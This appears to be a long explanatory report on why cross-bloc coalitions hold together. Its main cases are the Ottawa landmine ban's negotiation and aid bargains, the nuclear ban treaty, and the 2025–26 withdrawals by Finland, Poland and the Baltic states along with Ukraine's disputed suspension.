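# Cross-bloc coalitions in arms control, internet governance and frontier AI safety, and how long they last

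## What is a cross-bloc coalition, and how can its durability be judged?

Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led defence pact of former Soviet states, and Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In 2019 Kazakhstan nevertheless ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban treaty), which forbids its members to develop, test, possess or use such weapons. Russia opposes the treaty. According to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019), so do the other eight nuclear-armed states and the umbrella states, meaning countries such as Japan and Norway that have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's.

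A bloc is a lasting group of states that usually act together. NATO, the European Union and the CSTO are blocs, and so, more loosely, is the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that kept out of the Cold War alliances. A cross-bloc coalition is a set of states from different blocs that work together on one issue, often against the position of their usual allies, while remaining in their blocs. For example, Kazakhstan, Austria and Ireland have all joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but Kazakhstan is still in the CSTO, and Austria and Ireland are still in the European Union, most of whose members rely on American nuclear weapons. Much of the trouble that such coalitions run into comes from their members' having commitments to both the coalition and their bloc.

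Cooperation on one issue is also a poor guide to whether countries will cooperate on the next. *Different diplomatic tracks to disarmament* (Horn, 2018) compares three weapons treaties. Canada championed the process that banned landmines, and Australia championed the one that regulated the arms trade, but both tried to block progress on the third treaty, a ban on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller bomblets).

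### How states make treaties, and how they leave them

Much multilateral arms diplomacy takes place in consensus forums, such as the 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any one state can block a decision. This rule reassures the major military powers because other states cannot adopt a treaty there without their agreement. But it also means that a text must be acceptable to the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all at once, and often no such text exists.

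The alternative to a consensus forum is a conference that votes. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and end treaties, a conference by default adopts a text if two-thirds of the states present and voting support it. Governments that tire of a consensus forum can also set up a standalone treaty process, a negotiation outside the forum that is open to any state that accepts the aim. Garcia, in a study of humanitarian rules in the security field, notes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the existing frameworks, while the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations began inside UN channels. The nuclear ban mixes the two models, since states negotiated it at a UN conference but adopted it by vote, with 122 in favour.

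Such a process usually starts with a core group, a handful of governments that call the first meetings, draft the text and recruit others. They can finish quickly because the states most likely to object, which are usually the ones with most of the weapons, do not take part.

Once a treaty's text exists, a state joins it in steps, as Kazakhstan did with the nuclear ban treaty. Kazakhstan signed on 2 March 2018, according to *Kazakhstan*, a country profile by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaty. Signing signals an intention to join and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. Ratification does that, and it normally needs approval at home. Kazakhstan's president signed the ratification law, *On the ratification of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), on 3 July 2019,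 and the government deposited the ratification document with the UN on 29 August. The treaty still needed 50 ratifications to enter into force. The fiftieth came in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force and became binding 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

These distinctions matter when people count supporters. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, had signed, ratified or acceded to the nuclear ban (acceding means joining in one step, without signing first). Of those, 74 had signed and ratified and 4 had acceded. The other 21 had signed but not yet ratified, so they had not yet joined.

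Rules on reservations also affect how much strain a treaty can take. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exempt itself from part of the text. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all forbid reservations, so a government whose alliance conflicts with one of them cannot use a reservation to resolve the conflict. Either the negotiators write an exception that applies to every member, or that government stays out.

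A withdrawal clause sets out how a member may leave and how much notice it must give. The landmine ban requires six months' notice and the nuclear ban twelve. Under both, a state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to give notice early, so that the period runs out before a war starts.

A government can endorse a political declaration without parliamentary ratification, and no law binds the next government to it. Declarations are quick and require little commitment, and they can be a useful first step towards a treaty. The Broker's *Bottom up arms control* cites the Oslo declaration of 2007, in which a group of states undertook to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, though some of the governments present refused to sign. But a state can abandon a declaration by ignoring it, so the number of signatures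 is weak evidence that a coalition will last.

### Shared identity and shared interest

Amrita Narlikar, a scholar of international negotiation, developed a useful vocabulary for sorting coalitions from the record of developing countries in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) places coalitions on a spectrum between two types. Bloc-type coalitions are groups of like-minded states, united by shared ideas and identity, that try to take common positions on many subjects over many years. States form issue-based alliances to deal with one particular threat, and these alliances dissolve once the matter is settled.

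Narlikar and Tussie illustrate both types with the mid-1980s dispute among GATT members over whether to open a new round of talks that would cover trade in services. Ten developing countries, including India and Brazil, formed a bloc called the G10. They refused to accept services at all, demanded that older promises come first, and would not discuss their draft with other developing countries. Twenty other developing countries joined nine developed ones in an alliance led by Colombia and Switzerland, which delegates called the Café au Lait coalition. Its draft became the basis for the declaration that launched the Uruguay Round in 1986. In a 2003 book on these groups, Narlikar classes it as a "crossover" coalition, which is very close to what cross-bloc means.

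Cross-bloc coalitions are closer to the issue-based type than the bloc type, which is a reason to doubt their durability. Narlikar and Tussie found that most experiments with issue-based diplomacy after the Café au Lait coalition were short-lived and had little influence. States joined several alliances with contradictory aims, or left one when a subject they cared about more came up elsewhere. Bloc-type coalitions, by contrast, combined every member's demands in their agendas, which left them unable to compromise, and outsiders could split off members by meeting their individual demands. By the early 2000s developing countries had begun to build hybrids, which concentrated on a central issue but also appealed to a shared sense of having been treated unfairly. Narlikar and Tussie thought these would last longer.

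The distinction is also relevant to diplomats. A Brazilian diplomat credits Narlikar's work with helping Brazil manage a WTO coalition, in a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the British government's research assessment. Universities have a strong incentive to exaggerate their influence in these submissions.

This carries over only partly to weapons treaties. An article on E-International Relations, an academic website, argues that the campaign groups behind the cluster munition ban were unusually cohesive because they already knew one another from the landmine campaign, and so had ties of similarity as well as a shared issue. If that is right, an alliance over one issue can become something like a bloc if its members keep working together. But the evidence concerns campaigners, and governments were less consistent allies, with Canada the obvious example.

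In a 2003 article, Fen Osler Hampson and Holly Reid asked why the negotiations that banned landmines and created the International Criminal Court had succeeded. Both concerned human security, meaning the safety of people rather than states. Hill (2008), in *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants*, a doctoral thesis on the same two cases, sets out their argument. Scholars had offered four rival accounts of where new international rules come from. Cosmopolitans credited campaigners and other non-state groups. Minilateralists credited the great powers and expected any rule without their backing to collapse. Others pointed to small and middle powers, which can offer a way out when the great powers are deadlocked. Institutionalists pointed to bodies such as the UN, which supply a forum and legitimacy.

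Hampson and Reid thought that none of these explained the two cases alone, and that coalitions do best when they are large and pool all these sources of strength. A diverse coalition can name and shame governments that hold out, draw on a wider range of resources and bargaining skills, take risks, and use public support to put pressure on governments. Hill credits non-governmental organisations with much of this, including some jobs that states could not have done on their own. The minilateralist explanation fits least well, because the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

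Narlikar and Tussie treat a mixture of interests as a weakness that a coalition must manage, while Hampson and Reid treat a mixture of members as a strength. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the coalitions' different aims. A WTO coalition wants concessions from powerful states, which can win over its members one by one with separate offers. The landmine coalition wanted a treaty, and could write one without the powerful states' consent. This made its work harder later, when it had to influence countries that had not agreed to the treaty.

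### Four tests of durability

A coalition is durable if it keeps its members, if they keep their commitments under pressure, and if it goes on influencing outsiders. Four tests separate these things:

1. Membership: do the states that joined stay in?
2. Compliance: do they keep their commitments when doing so is costly?
3. Pressure: does the group hold its position when a patron, the powerful state on which a member depends for defence or trade, leans on it?
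4. Influence: do states outside the coalition change what they do?

The evidence for membership, compliance, pressure and influence varies widely in quality. Membership is on the public record. Assessing compliance takes monitoring and legal judgement, and the parties may contest the verdict. In 2024, for example, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found that Kazakhstan was breaking the ban on assisting prohibited activity by letting Russia use a test range for missiles, but Kazakhstan denies this. Pressure mostly happens in private, so researchers depend on what diplomats will tell them, often anonymously. Influence is the hardest to assess because researchers have to guess what an outsider would have done anyway.

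A coalition can pass the pressure test but fail the influence test, as the G22 did at the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún. The group of 22 developing countries, led by Brazil, India and China, demanded that rich countries cut their farm subsidies and open their markets. It was not a cross-bloc coalition in the full sense, since all its members came from the developing world, but their interests were badly divided. Brazil and Argentina wanted to export food, while India wanted to protect some 650 million people who lived off small farms. Observers expected the group to fall apart on the last day. Narlikar and Tussie report, from interviews with delegates, that the United States offered some Central American members tariff quotas and threatened to slow down regional trade integration. The group held together but won nothing, because the conference collapsed without an agreement.

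Two years later that second verdict looked too harsh, which shows why a judgement of durability should state its date. Draper and Sally (2005), in *Developing Country Coalitions in Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, found the group, by then known as the G20, still intact and at the centre of the farm talks. The United States and the EU were both moving towards its position on access to agricultural markets, but it was still unclear whether they would do so on subsidies.

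A judgement of durability needs to specify which group it covers, because the governments that write a text and the states that later join it are not the same. The core group that writes it is small, and its members have usually spent money and goodwill on the outcome. Patrons press hardest during drafting, so the pressure test applies to the core group early. The wider membership may include many states that never owned the weapon and gave up little by renouncing it. Their continued membership is weaker evidence of durability than that of a state with a hostile neighbour and a full arsenal.

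How the core group recruits may matter too. An article in The Broker compares the landmine coalition with the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It concludes that the legitimacy of such groups depends on whether they grow from the bottom up and recruit openly, but acknowledges that its sample is very small.

A single treaty can perform very differently on different tests of durability, as the nuclear ban treaty shows. Its members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November 2026 and closed it with a joint declaration. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states outside the treaty to ratify it (allAfrica, 2026). A year earlier, no nuclear-armed state had joined, according to the Arms Control Association.

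## How did NATO members, neutral states and mined countries agree to ban landmines?

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive, buried or left on the surface, that goes off when a person steps on or comes near it. Armies once laid mines mainly to protect their perimeters. Later they scattered them from aircraft and artillery, often without recording where they fell. The mines went on killing people, most of them civilians, long after the fighting stopped. Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique were among the countries that suffered most in the early 1990s.

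International law at the time restricted mines but did not ban them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate, has a protocol on mines. Its members met in Vienna and Geneva between September 1995 and May 1996 to tighten that protocol by consensus. They extended the rules to civil wars, outlawed anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find, and required scattered mines to destroy themselves. But they also redefined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so an army might keep a mine by claiming it had some other main purpose. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), by two members of the Red Cross delegation to the later treaty talks, reports that more than 40 states already wanted a total ban. The International Committee of the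 Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, called the new rules on mines "woefully inadequate", according to Global Policy Forum.

### Canada's deadline

The states that would write the ban began meeting before the CCW review ended. On 19 January 1996 Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland met the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of non-governmental organisations, to look for another route to a ban, according to Kirkey, in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*. When the review closed in May, Canada offered to host a conference of states that favoured a ban.

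Fifty states took part in that conference in Ottawa in October 1996, and another 24 came as observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty that did not yet exist. He had not warned most of them. According to the Wilson Center's report of a talk by Kirkey, American officials felt ambushed, and the State Department thought Canada had damaged the trust between the two countries.

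Austria then circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 0, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution proposed by the United States that urged states to conclude a ban. Governments discussed Austria's text in Vienna in February 1997 and argued about verification in Bonn in April. In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a total ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading anti-personnel mines.

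The Brussels declaration also decided who could vote at the final negotiation in Oslo that September. States that had endorsed it were full participants, and everyone else, including Russia, India and Pakistan, could only observe. All the voters had therefore accepted the aim in writing before the hardest bargaining began. If consensus failed on any point, the rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle it. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report from the conference, the chairman, South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, never called a vote. He judged where the majority lay and moved on. The delegates had tabled at least 57 amendments, but they adopted the treaty on 18 September, before their three weeks were up.

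On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It came into force on 1 March 1999, after Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify it.

### The core group and its partners

*Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, names ten governments as the core group: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Colombia joined them early in 1997. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway belonged to NATO. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland were neutral, and the first two were members of the European Union. Colombia, the Philippines and South Africa were in the Non-Aligned Movement. A longer list in the same history adds Germany and three badly mined countries: Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Nicaragua.

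The group included rich and poor countries, and both NATO members and neutral states, but no two members were military rivals. Russia and its allies were absent, as were the countries of the Middle East and South Asia.

The ICBL and the ICRC were useful in different ways. Six organisations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany founded the ICBL in 1992, with the American activist Jody Williams as its coordinator. The ICBL could criticise governments by name, which the ICRC's neutrality ruled out. The ICRC could talk to soldiers, which mattered because defence ministries owned the mines. From 1993 it brought officers, diplomats and mine clearers together, and it commissioned a study of 26 conflicts that found few cases where armies had used mines lawfully. That finding, quoted in *Towards Ottawa* (Naidoo and McMillin, 1997), undercut the CCW approach of teaching armies to use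 mines responsibly.

Governments and campaigners also worked together in ways that diplomats found improper. At least four delegations at Oslo (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a representative of a non-governmental organisation. UNODA (2019), a collection of essays published by the UN's disarmament office, describes how a Canadian ambassador took a Canadian campaigner along to see Australia's foreign minister. The campaigner promptly told Australian groups how strongly the ministry opposed a ban, and they organised a conference to change its position. Australia signed the Brussels declaration in August.

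African states had begun with more modest requests. In June 1995 the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), then the continent's main political body, asked its members to join the CCW and rich countries to give more help with clearance. Eighteen of Africa's 53 states had mines in the ground, and Naidoo and McMillin put six of them among the world's twelve most heavily mined countries. South Africa banned its own mines in February 1997, a week before the ICBL's annual conference in Mozambique. In May most of the participants at an OAU conference near Johannesburg backed Canada's process, and 32 African states later went to Oslo.

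### What poor mined states got from the deal

Heavily mined countries had reason to be wary of the treaty because Austria's first draft gave members five years to clear their land, with a possible two-year extension. Several states replied that clearance could take them decades, so joining would mean making a promise they could not keep. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that Mozambique had as many as 3 million mines in the ground and had removed 30,000 in the previous five years. At that rate, clearance would have taken about 500 years.

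The negotiators considered having no deadline for some areas. The ICRC objected that this would remove any urgency, and proposed the compromise that became Article 5. Each member must clear all the mined land under its control within ten years of joining. A member that cannot do so may ask the others for up to ten more years, explaining what it has done and what is stopping it, and they decide by majority vote. It can then ask again. A poor country could therefore join in good faith even if it expected to need more than ten years, and donors could see from its extension requests where money was needed.

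Article 6 gives members a right to seek and receive help, and requires those "in a position to do so" to provide it for clearance, for destroying stockpiles and for the care of mine victims. The treaty sets no amounts and does not require any country to declare that it is in a position to pay. The first three Austrian drafts contained no measures to help victims. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed for such measures, and the ICBL got the text extended from medical care to social and economic reintegration. But the conference refused to put victim assistance among the core obligations in Article 1.

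The money did come. Carnegie (2000) counted $211 million from 17 donors in 1999, and UNODA puts the total over twenty years at more than $10 billion. How much of this the treaty produced is less clear. President Clinton said in September 1997 that the United States, which never joined the treaty, planned to spend $68 million on clearance the following year, almost as much as the rest of the world combined. Mined countries would have received some aid without a ban, but the treaty also gave them a clearance deadline, a yearly report to file, and a meeting at which donors had to listen to them.

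By 2019, 33 states, including Mozambique, had finished clearing their land of mines, and all but Nepal were treaty members. Clearance teams worldwide had destroyed at least 4.6 million anti-personnel mines in twenty years, which suggests that the old estimate of 3 million for Mozambique alone was far too high. The UNODA chapter on clearance attributes slow progress elsewhere more to weak political will than to lack of funds. Some members did not clear a single mined area in their first ten years.

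In return, these countries agreed to give up a cheap weapon, sometimes in the middle of a war. Angola signed in 1997 but, according to Human Rights Watch, kept using mines extensively against UNITA rebels, who also used them. Angola had not yet ratified the treaty, but laying mines was inconsistent with having signed it.

### What richer members gave up

NATO members and neutrals had little land to clear and much larger stocks to destroy. They had four years to do it.

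| State | Anti-personnel mines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (member) | 7.1 million destroyed | UNODA |
| Turkmenistan (member) | 6.6 million destroyed | UNODA |
| Japan (member) | 1 million destroyed | UNODA |
| Chile (member) | 299,219 destroyed | UNODA |
| China (non-member) | 110 million held, estimate in 2000 | Carnegie |
| Russia (non-member) | 60–70 million held, estimate in 2000 | Carnegie |
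| United States (non-member) | 11 million held, estimate in 2000 | Carnegie |
| Pakistan (non-member) | 6 million held, estimate in 2000 | Carnegie |

Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland each destroyed more than a million landmines. Canada had only 92,551, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Japan paid private contractors about $17.8 million, or roughly $18 a mine. By 2019, 92 members of the treaty had together destroyed more than 55 million mines.

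The treaty let its members keep some useful weapons. The ban does not cover mines that a soldier fires by remote control or anti-vehicle mines, even those with anti-handling devices, which set the mine off when somebody tampers with it. Members may also keep a small stock of banned mines for training. The treaty has no interoperability clause, which would let members fight alongside allies that still use the banned weapon, so Canada declared when it ratified that merely taking part in a UN operation with a state that used mines would not count as forbidden assistance.

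In exchange, these governments gained a popular cause while giving up little. Canada gained a reputation for leadership. In Britain, the new Labour government took up the ban in 1997, and public support for it grew after Princess Diana, who had walked through an Angolan minefield in January, died that August. Japan's foreign minister said it made no sense to pay for clearing Cambodia's mines while rejecting the treaty.

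Finland was neutral, but it shares a long border with Russia and flatly rejected the ban at the conference. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, stayed out in 1997 because each was wary of the other. In April 2001 they announced that they would join the ban together.

### Why Oslo refused the American demands

The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would take part in Oslo. It brought a list of changes, and the Institute for Policy Studies says that it insisted on having the whole package. Five demands were on the table at one time or another:

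- an exception for Korea, where the United States wanted to keep mines on the border with the North;
- permission to keep "mixed systems", packs that scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing them on foot;
- a delay of nine years before certain obligations applied;
- a right to withdraw if attacked;
- a right to make reservations.

The case for an exception in Korea was serious. The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) put the number of American troops there at 37,000, and Clinton said that they and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul. He also argued that mines along the demilitarised zone were not causing the harm the treaty was meant to end, because there were no villages or civilians there. This was an overstatement, since one South Korean village, Daeseong-dong,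 lies inside the zone. During the talks the American delegation dropped its request for the geographic exception and asked for the nine-year delay, which would have let it keep mines in Korea during that time.

The dispute over mixed systems was about which anti-handling devices the treaty would allow. The text allowed devices that were part of an anti-vehicle mine, attached to it or placed under it. The United States wanted to add "or near", so that the small mines around an anti-tank mine would count as its anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that the proposal was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems and banned America's. But a device attached to a mine threatens somebody who interferes with it, while a separate mine nearby threatens anyone who walks past, and nobody could say how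 close counted as near.

Several allies were willing to make concessions to the United States. Australia, Germany and Spain supported some of its demands, and Japan also wanted a delay. Even Canada wavered. Its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late one night to discuss a compromise limited to a long deferral, and campaigners who suspected a deal booed Axworthy in the conference hall. Maslen and Herby report that delegates considered a transition period open to any state. The American delegation thought it inadequate, and the idea was dropped.

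The NATO allies could not have secured a deal by themselves. Ninety states could vote and a disputed amendment needed 60 votes, so 31 opponents could block it. The African states had resolved to accept only an immediate ban without exceptions, and Velin thought there were enough of them to block any concession. Her list of full participants includes 26 African states, so they probably needed a few more votes, which the core group could easily have supplied. NATO did not try to impose a common position on its members. In July its leaders had taken note of both Canada's process and the rival talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which worked by consensus.

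The delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much. Russia and China were not going to sign any clear ban, so a weaker text would at best have added the United States. It would also have been hard to grant an exception for Korea and refuse other states with security concerns. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines when its territory was in serious danger, and Kuwait and Turkey complained that the text ignored their security needs.

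The conference moved away from the US position on withdrawal. Mexico had proposed that no withdrawal take effect during an armed conflict, arguing that the rules matter most then, and the final clause adopts that principle. On 17 September the United States gave up its proposals and announced that it would not sign.

### Effects on states that stayed out

More than 50 states had produced anti-personnel mines, and 41 of them stopped before or when they joined the treaty. It is harder to establish whether the ban changed the behaviour of states that never joined. Campaigners argue that it did, by stigmatising mines so that using them damages a state's reputation.

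Governments seem to be using landmines less. In 1999 Human Rights Watch reported allegations that Russia had laid new mines in Dagestan, and that new mines had been laid in the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Jody Williams wrote in the UNODA volume that, by 2019, only two states outside the treaty had used mines in recent years. Ukraine's foreign ministry would dispute that number, since it says Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2014, and on a mass scale since 2022. In 2018, 169 states voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty and none voted against. About half of the non-members have usually voted for it.

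Stocks fell too. In 2014 the United States disclosed a stockpile of 3 million mines, after earlier reporting more than 10 million, and said it would stop producing them and would not use them outside Korea. China reported fewer than 5 million, compared with an earlier estimate of 110 million. Nobody knows how much of that difference is due to destruction and how much to a bad estimate.

The decline in trade is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect, because it began before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, and Russia says it suspended exports of certain types in December 1994. Non-members can also reverse their own restrictions. The Trump administration lifted the limits on American use in 2020, and the Biden administration restored them in 2022, again with an exception for Korea.

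Armed groups are a further difficulty. Fifty-two had signed a pledge against mines by 2019, but most new contamination in member states came from home-made mines laid by groups such as Islamic State, the Taliban and Boko Haram. The ban covers these devices, but such groups have little reputation to lose. The main figures on use, production and stocks come from Landmine Monitor, which the ICBL set up. Its researchers have the best data on the subject but also a stake in showing that the ban works.

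The treaty probably made governments outside it more reluctant to use mines. The size of the effect is uncertain, because many officers had come to doubt the weapon anyway.

### Did the members give up anything they needed?

Critics of the treaty said it mostly united countries that could do without mines. The Arms Control Association calculated that nearly three quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem. American officials pointed out that more than half of the Conference on Disarmament's 61 members had not committed to signing, and that these states accounted for half or more of past activity with mines. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) sets out the Clinton administration's view that only a ban including the main producers and exporters would do much humanitarian good. The committee added that American self-destructing mines had hurt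 hardly any civilians, citing tests of 32,000 mines in which one went off an hour late.

The campaign's own arguments partly support the critics. To win over defence ministries, campaigners had collected statements from soldiers that mines were of little use. The retired Marine Corps commandant Alfred Gray, for example, said that American mines killed more Americans than anyone else. If the soldiers were right, the members gave up little.

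Some members, such as Angola, Mozambique, Greece and Turkey, did give up a weapon they were using or might need. Italy had been a large producer, and former exporters such as Argentina and Spain joined too. Their joining mattered because many of the worst-hit countries had suffered from imported mines, as the Senate committee itself observed. An exemption for self-destructing mines would have favoured rich armies while requiring poor ones to disarm. The critics preferred to work through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but it never negotiated a ban, or even the export moratorium that Washington wanted as a first step. Canada's supporters had some part in that failure. Velin's sources said that Ottawa was happy to see the Geneva talks blocked until its own treaty was ready.

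The critics were closest to being right about European states that gave up mines when they did not expect to be invaded. Five such states near Russia left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

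## Why did five European states leave the landmine ban, and why did others stay?

The move to leave began on 18 March 2025, when the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, as the Arms Control Association reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. They argued that the threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that their armies needed more freedom in how they defended the border. Lithuania had left the cluster munition ban earlier the same month. Two weeks after the joint recommendation, Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced that his government would also prepare to leave the landmine treaty.

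The parliaments approved the withdrawals by very wide margins. The notice dates below are from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), which the members adopted at their annual meeting in Geneva that December. The dates the withdrawals took effect are from Donmez (2025), *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*.

| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
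|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June, 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The three Baltic governments gave notice of withdrawal on the same day. Poland gave notice last because its bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

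Estonia stands out because its minister, Hanno Pevkur, said when the ministers made their recommendation that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines, but that the region should decide together. At least one of the five therefore left partly out of solidarity with its neighbours, so the exits look less like five separate military judgements than they do in the table.

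No humanitarian disarmament treaty, meaning one that bans or limits a weapon because of the harm it does to people, had lost so many members before.

### Why a worried government leaves early

Under Article 20 of the treaty, a government that wants to leave must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The other members cannot refuse. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but a state at war on that date stays bound until the war ends.

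If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, five months after Estonia gave notice, the ban would have continued to apply to Estonia for the whole war. If Estonia had waited to see whether the threat was real, it could have been unable to leave until the war ended.

Ukraine had waited. It joined the treaty in 2006 and was at war when it decided that it wanted out.

### Ukraine's "suspension"

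President Volodymyr Zelensky approved a withdrawal at the end of June 2025, but under Article 20 it could not have taken effect until the war ended. On 18 July Ukraine instead told the UN Secretary-General that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty from 17 July.

The treaty's exit clause does not mention suspension. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts all say the treaty does not allow it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic set out the legal case in September, and campaigners relied on it in Handicap International's *Joint statement on Ukraine's suspension of Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and they may not make reservations. Above all, a right to suspend in wartime would make the last part of Article 20 pointless, because a state at war, which that part bars from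 withdrawing, could get the same result by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

Ukraine's best counter-argument rests on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state end or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A court would probably not accept this, because the negotiators plainly foresaw that a member might be attacked when they refused an American request for a right to withdraw in that situation.

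Ukraine's moral case for leaving the ban is stronger than its legal one. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine on a huge scale, which according to the Ukrainian foreign ministry gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Legally, Ukraine was already breaking the ban before it announced its withdrawal. It had never finished destroying its Soviet-era stocks, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply it with new anti-personnel mines. But Ukraine will have to live with any mines it lays, and almost a quarter of its territory may already contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

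Other members objected, some more formally than others. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland wrote to the Secretary-General on 17 October, Norway on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. All five had belonged to the core group that wrote the treaty. Ireland, another founder, objected directly to Ukraine. Australia and Britain issued a joint statement. At the December meeting, Britain spoke sympathetically of the "impossible choices" facing Ukraine but insisted that the treaty does not allow suspension.

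In their final report, the members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, called on Ukraine to "further engage" and invited it to continue a dialogue. They did not set a deadline or threaten a penalty. New Zealand complained that the text was too weak. Ukraine did not attend but had sent an updated plan for clearing its mined land, which the members welcomed.

Norwegian People's Aid (2025), a mine-clearance charity that spoke for several campaign groups at the meeting, saw Ukraine's suspension as a danger to other treaties too. Campaigners fear that if one state can suspend a humanitarian rule when it is under attack, others will do the same with other rules. This worry seems reasonable because Ukraine's suspension, unlike the five withdrawals, did not follow the procedure that every member had accepted.

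### What the five have done since

All five departing states promised to keep observing the laws of war and supporting mine clearance. Finland affirmed the treaty's humanitarian principles in *Universalizing the Convention* (2025), its statement to the December meeting, a few weeks before its withdrawal took effect.

They are also rearming. Finland plans to buy one million anti-personnel mines, about as many as it had destroyed by the end of 2015 to comply with the treaty. Lithuania planned to start making mines with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Poland intends to make its own. In autumn 2025, all five abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the yearly resolution supporting the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the abstentions "deeply regrettable". Many states that never joined the treaty vote for the resolution.

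Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition does not list any of the five among the governments it found to have laid new mines. The five seem to want a stock of mines they can lay quickly in a crisis, which would be the real test of their restraint.

Critics question what anti-personnel mines will add, since the treaty already allowed anti-vehicle and remote-controlled mines. These countries left the treaty for the one type that a civilian can set off as easily as a soldier. Defence ministries reply that Russia attacks with infantry as well as tanks, and that Ukraine has shown how much minefields slow an army down. The war does support the point about minefields, but it is harder to tell how much of the effect came from anti-personnel mines, because both sides mixed them with anti-tank mines and covered the minefields with artillery and drones.

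### Finland left and Norway stayed

Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and Norway is the only one still in the treaty. Finland is the most similar of the other five. Both are rich Nordic democracies with conscript armies, and they work together on many subjects, including a joint initiative on AI.

Geography accounts for some of the difference. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, much of it forest, and its southern end is close to the country's main cities. Norway's is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north. During the Cold War, Norwegian planners expected to mount their main defence hundreds of kilometres further west. Mines that slow infantry in woodland are more useful to Finland, which has to cover a long front with a mostly reservist army.

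Border length and terrain don't fully explain which states left. Poland left, though its border with Russia is hardly longer than that of Norway, which stayed. Poland does have another 400 kilometres of border with Belarus, but Estonia also left, and much of its border with Russia runs through a lake and a river. Terrain doesn't explain the timing either. Finland had the same forests when it joined the ban in 2012, and it had no allies bound to defend it then. It had joined NATO by the time it left, but its view of what Russia might do had changed.

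Stockpiles explain very little about why Finland left and Norway stayed. Both had already destroyed their mines, apart from any kept for training, Norway in the 1990s and Finland by 2015. If anything, the cost of buying a new arsenal should have discouraged Finland from leaving.

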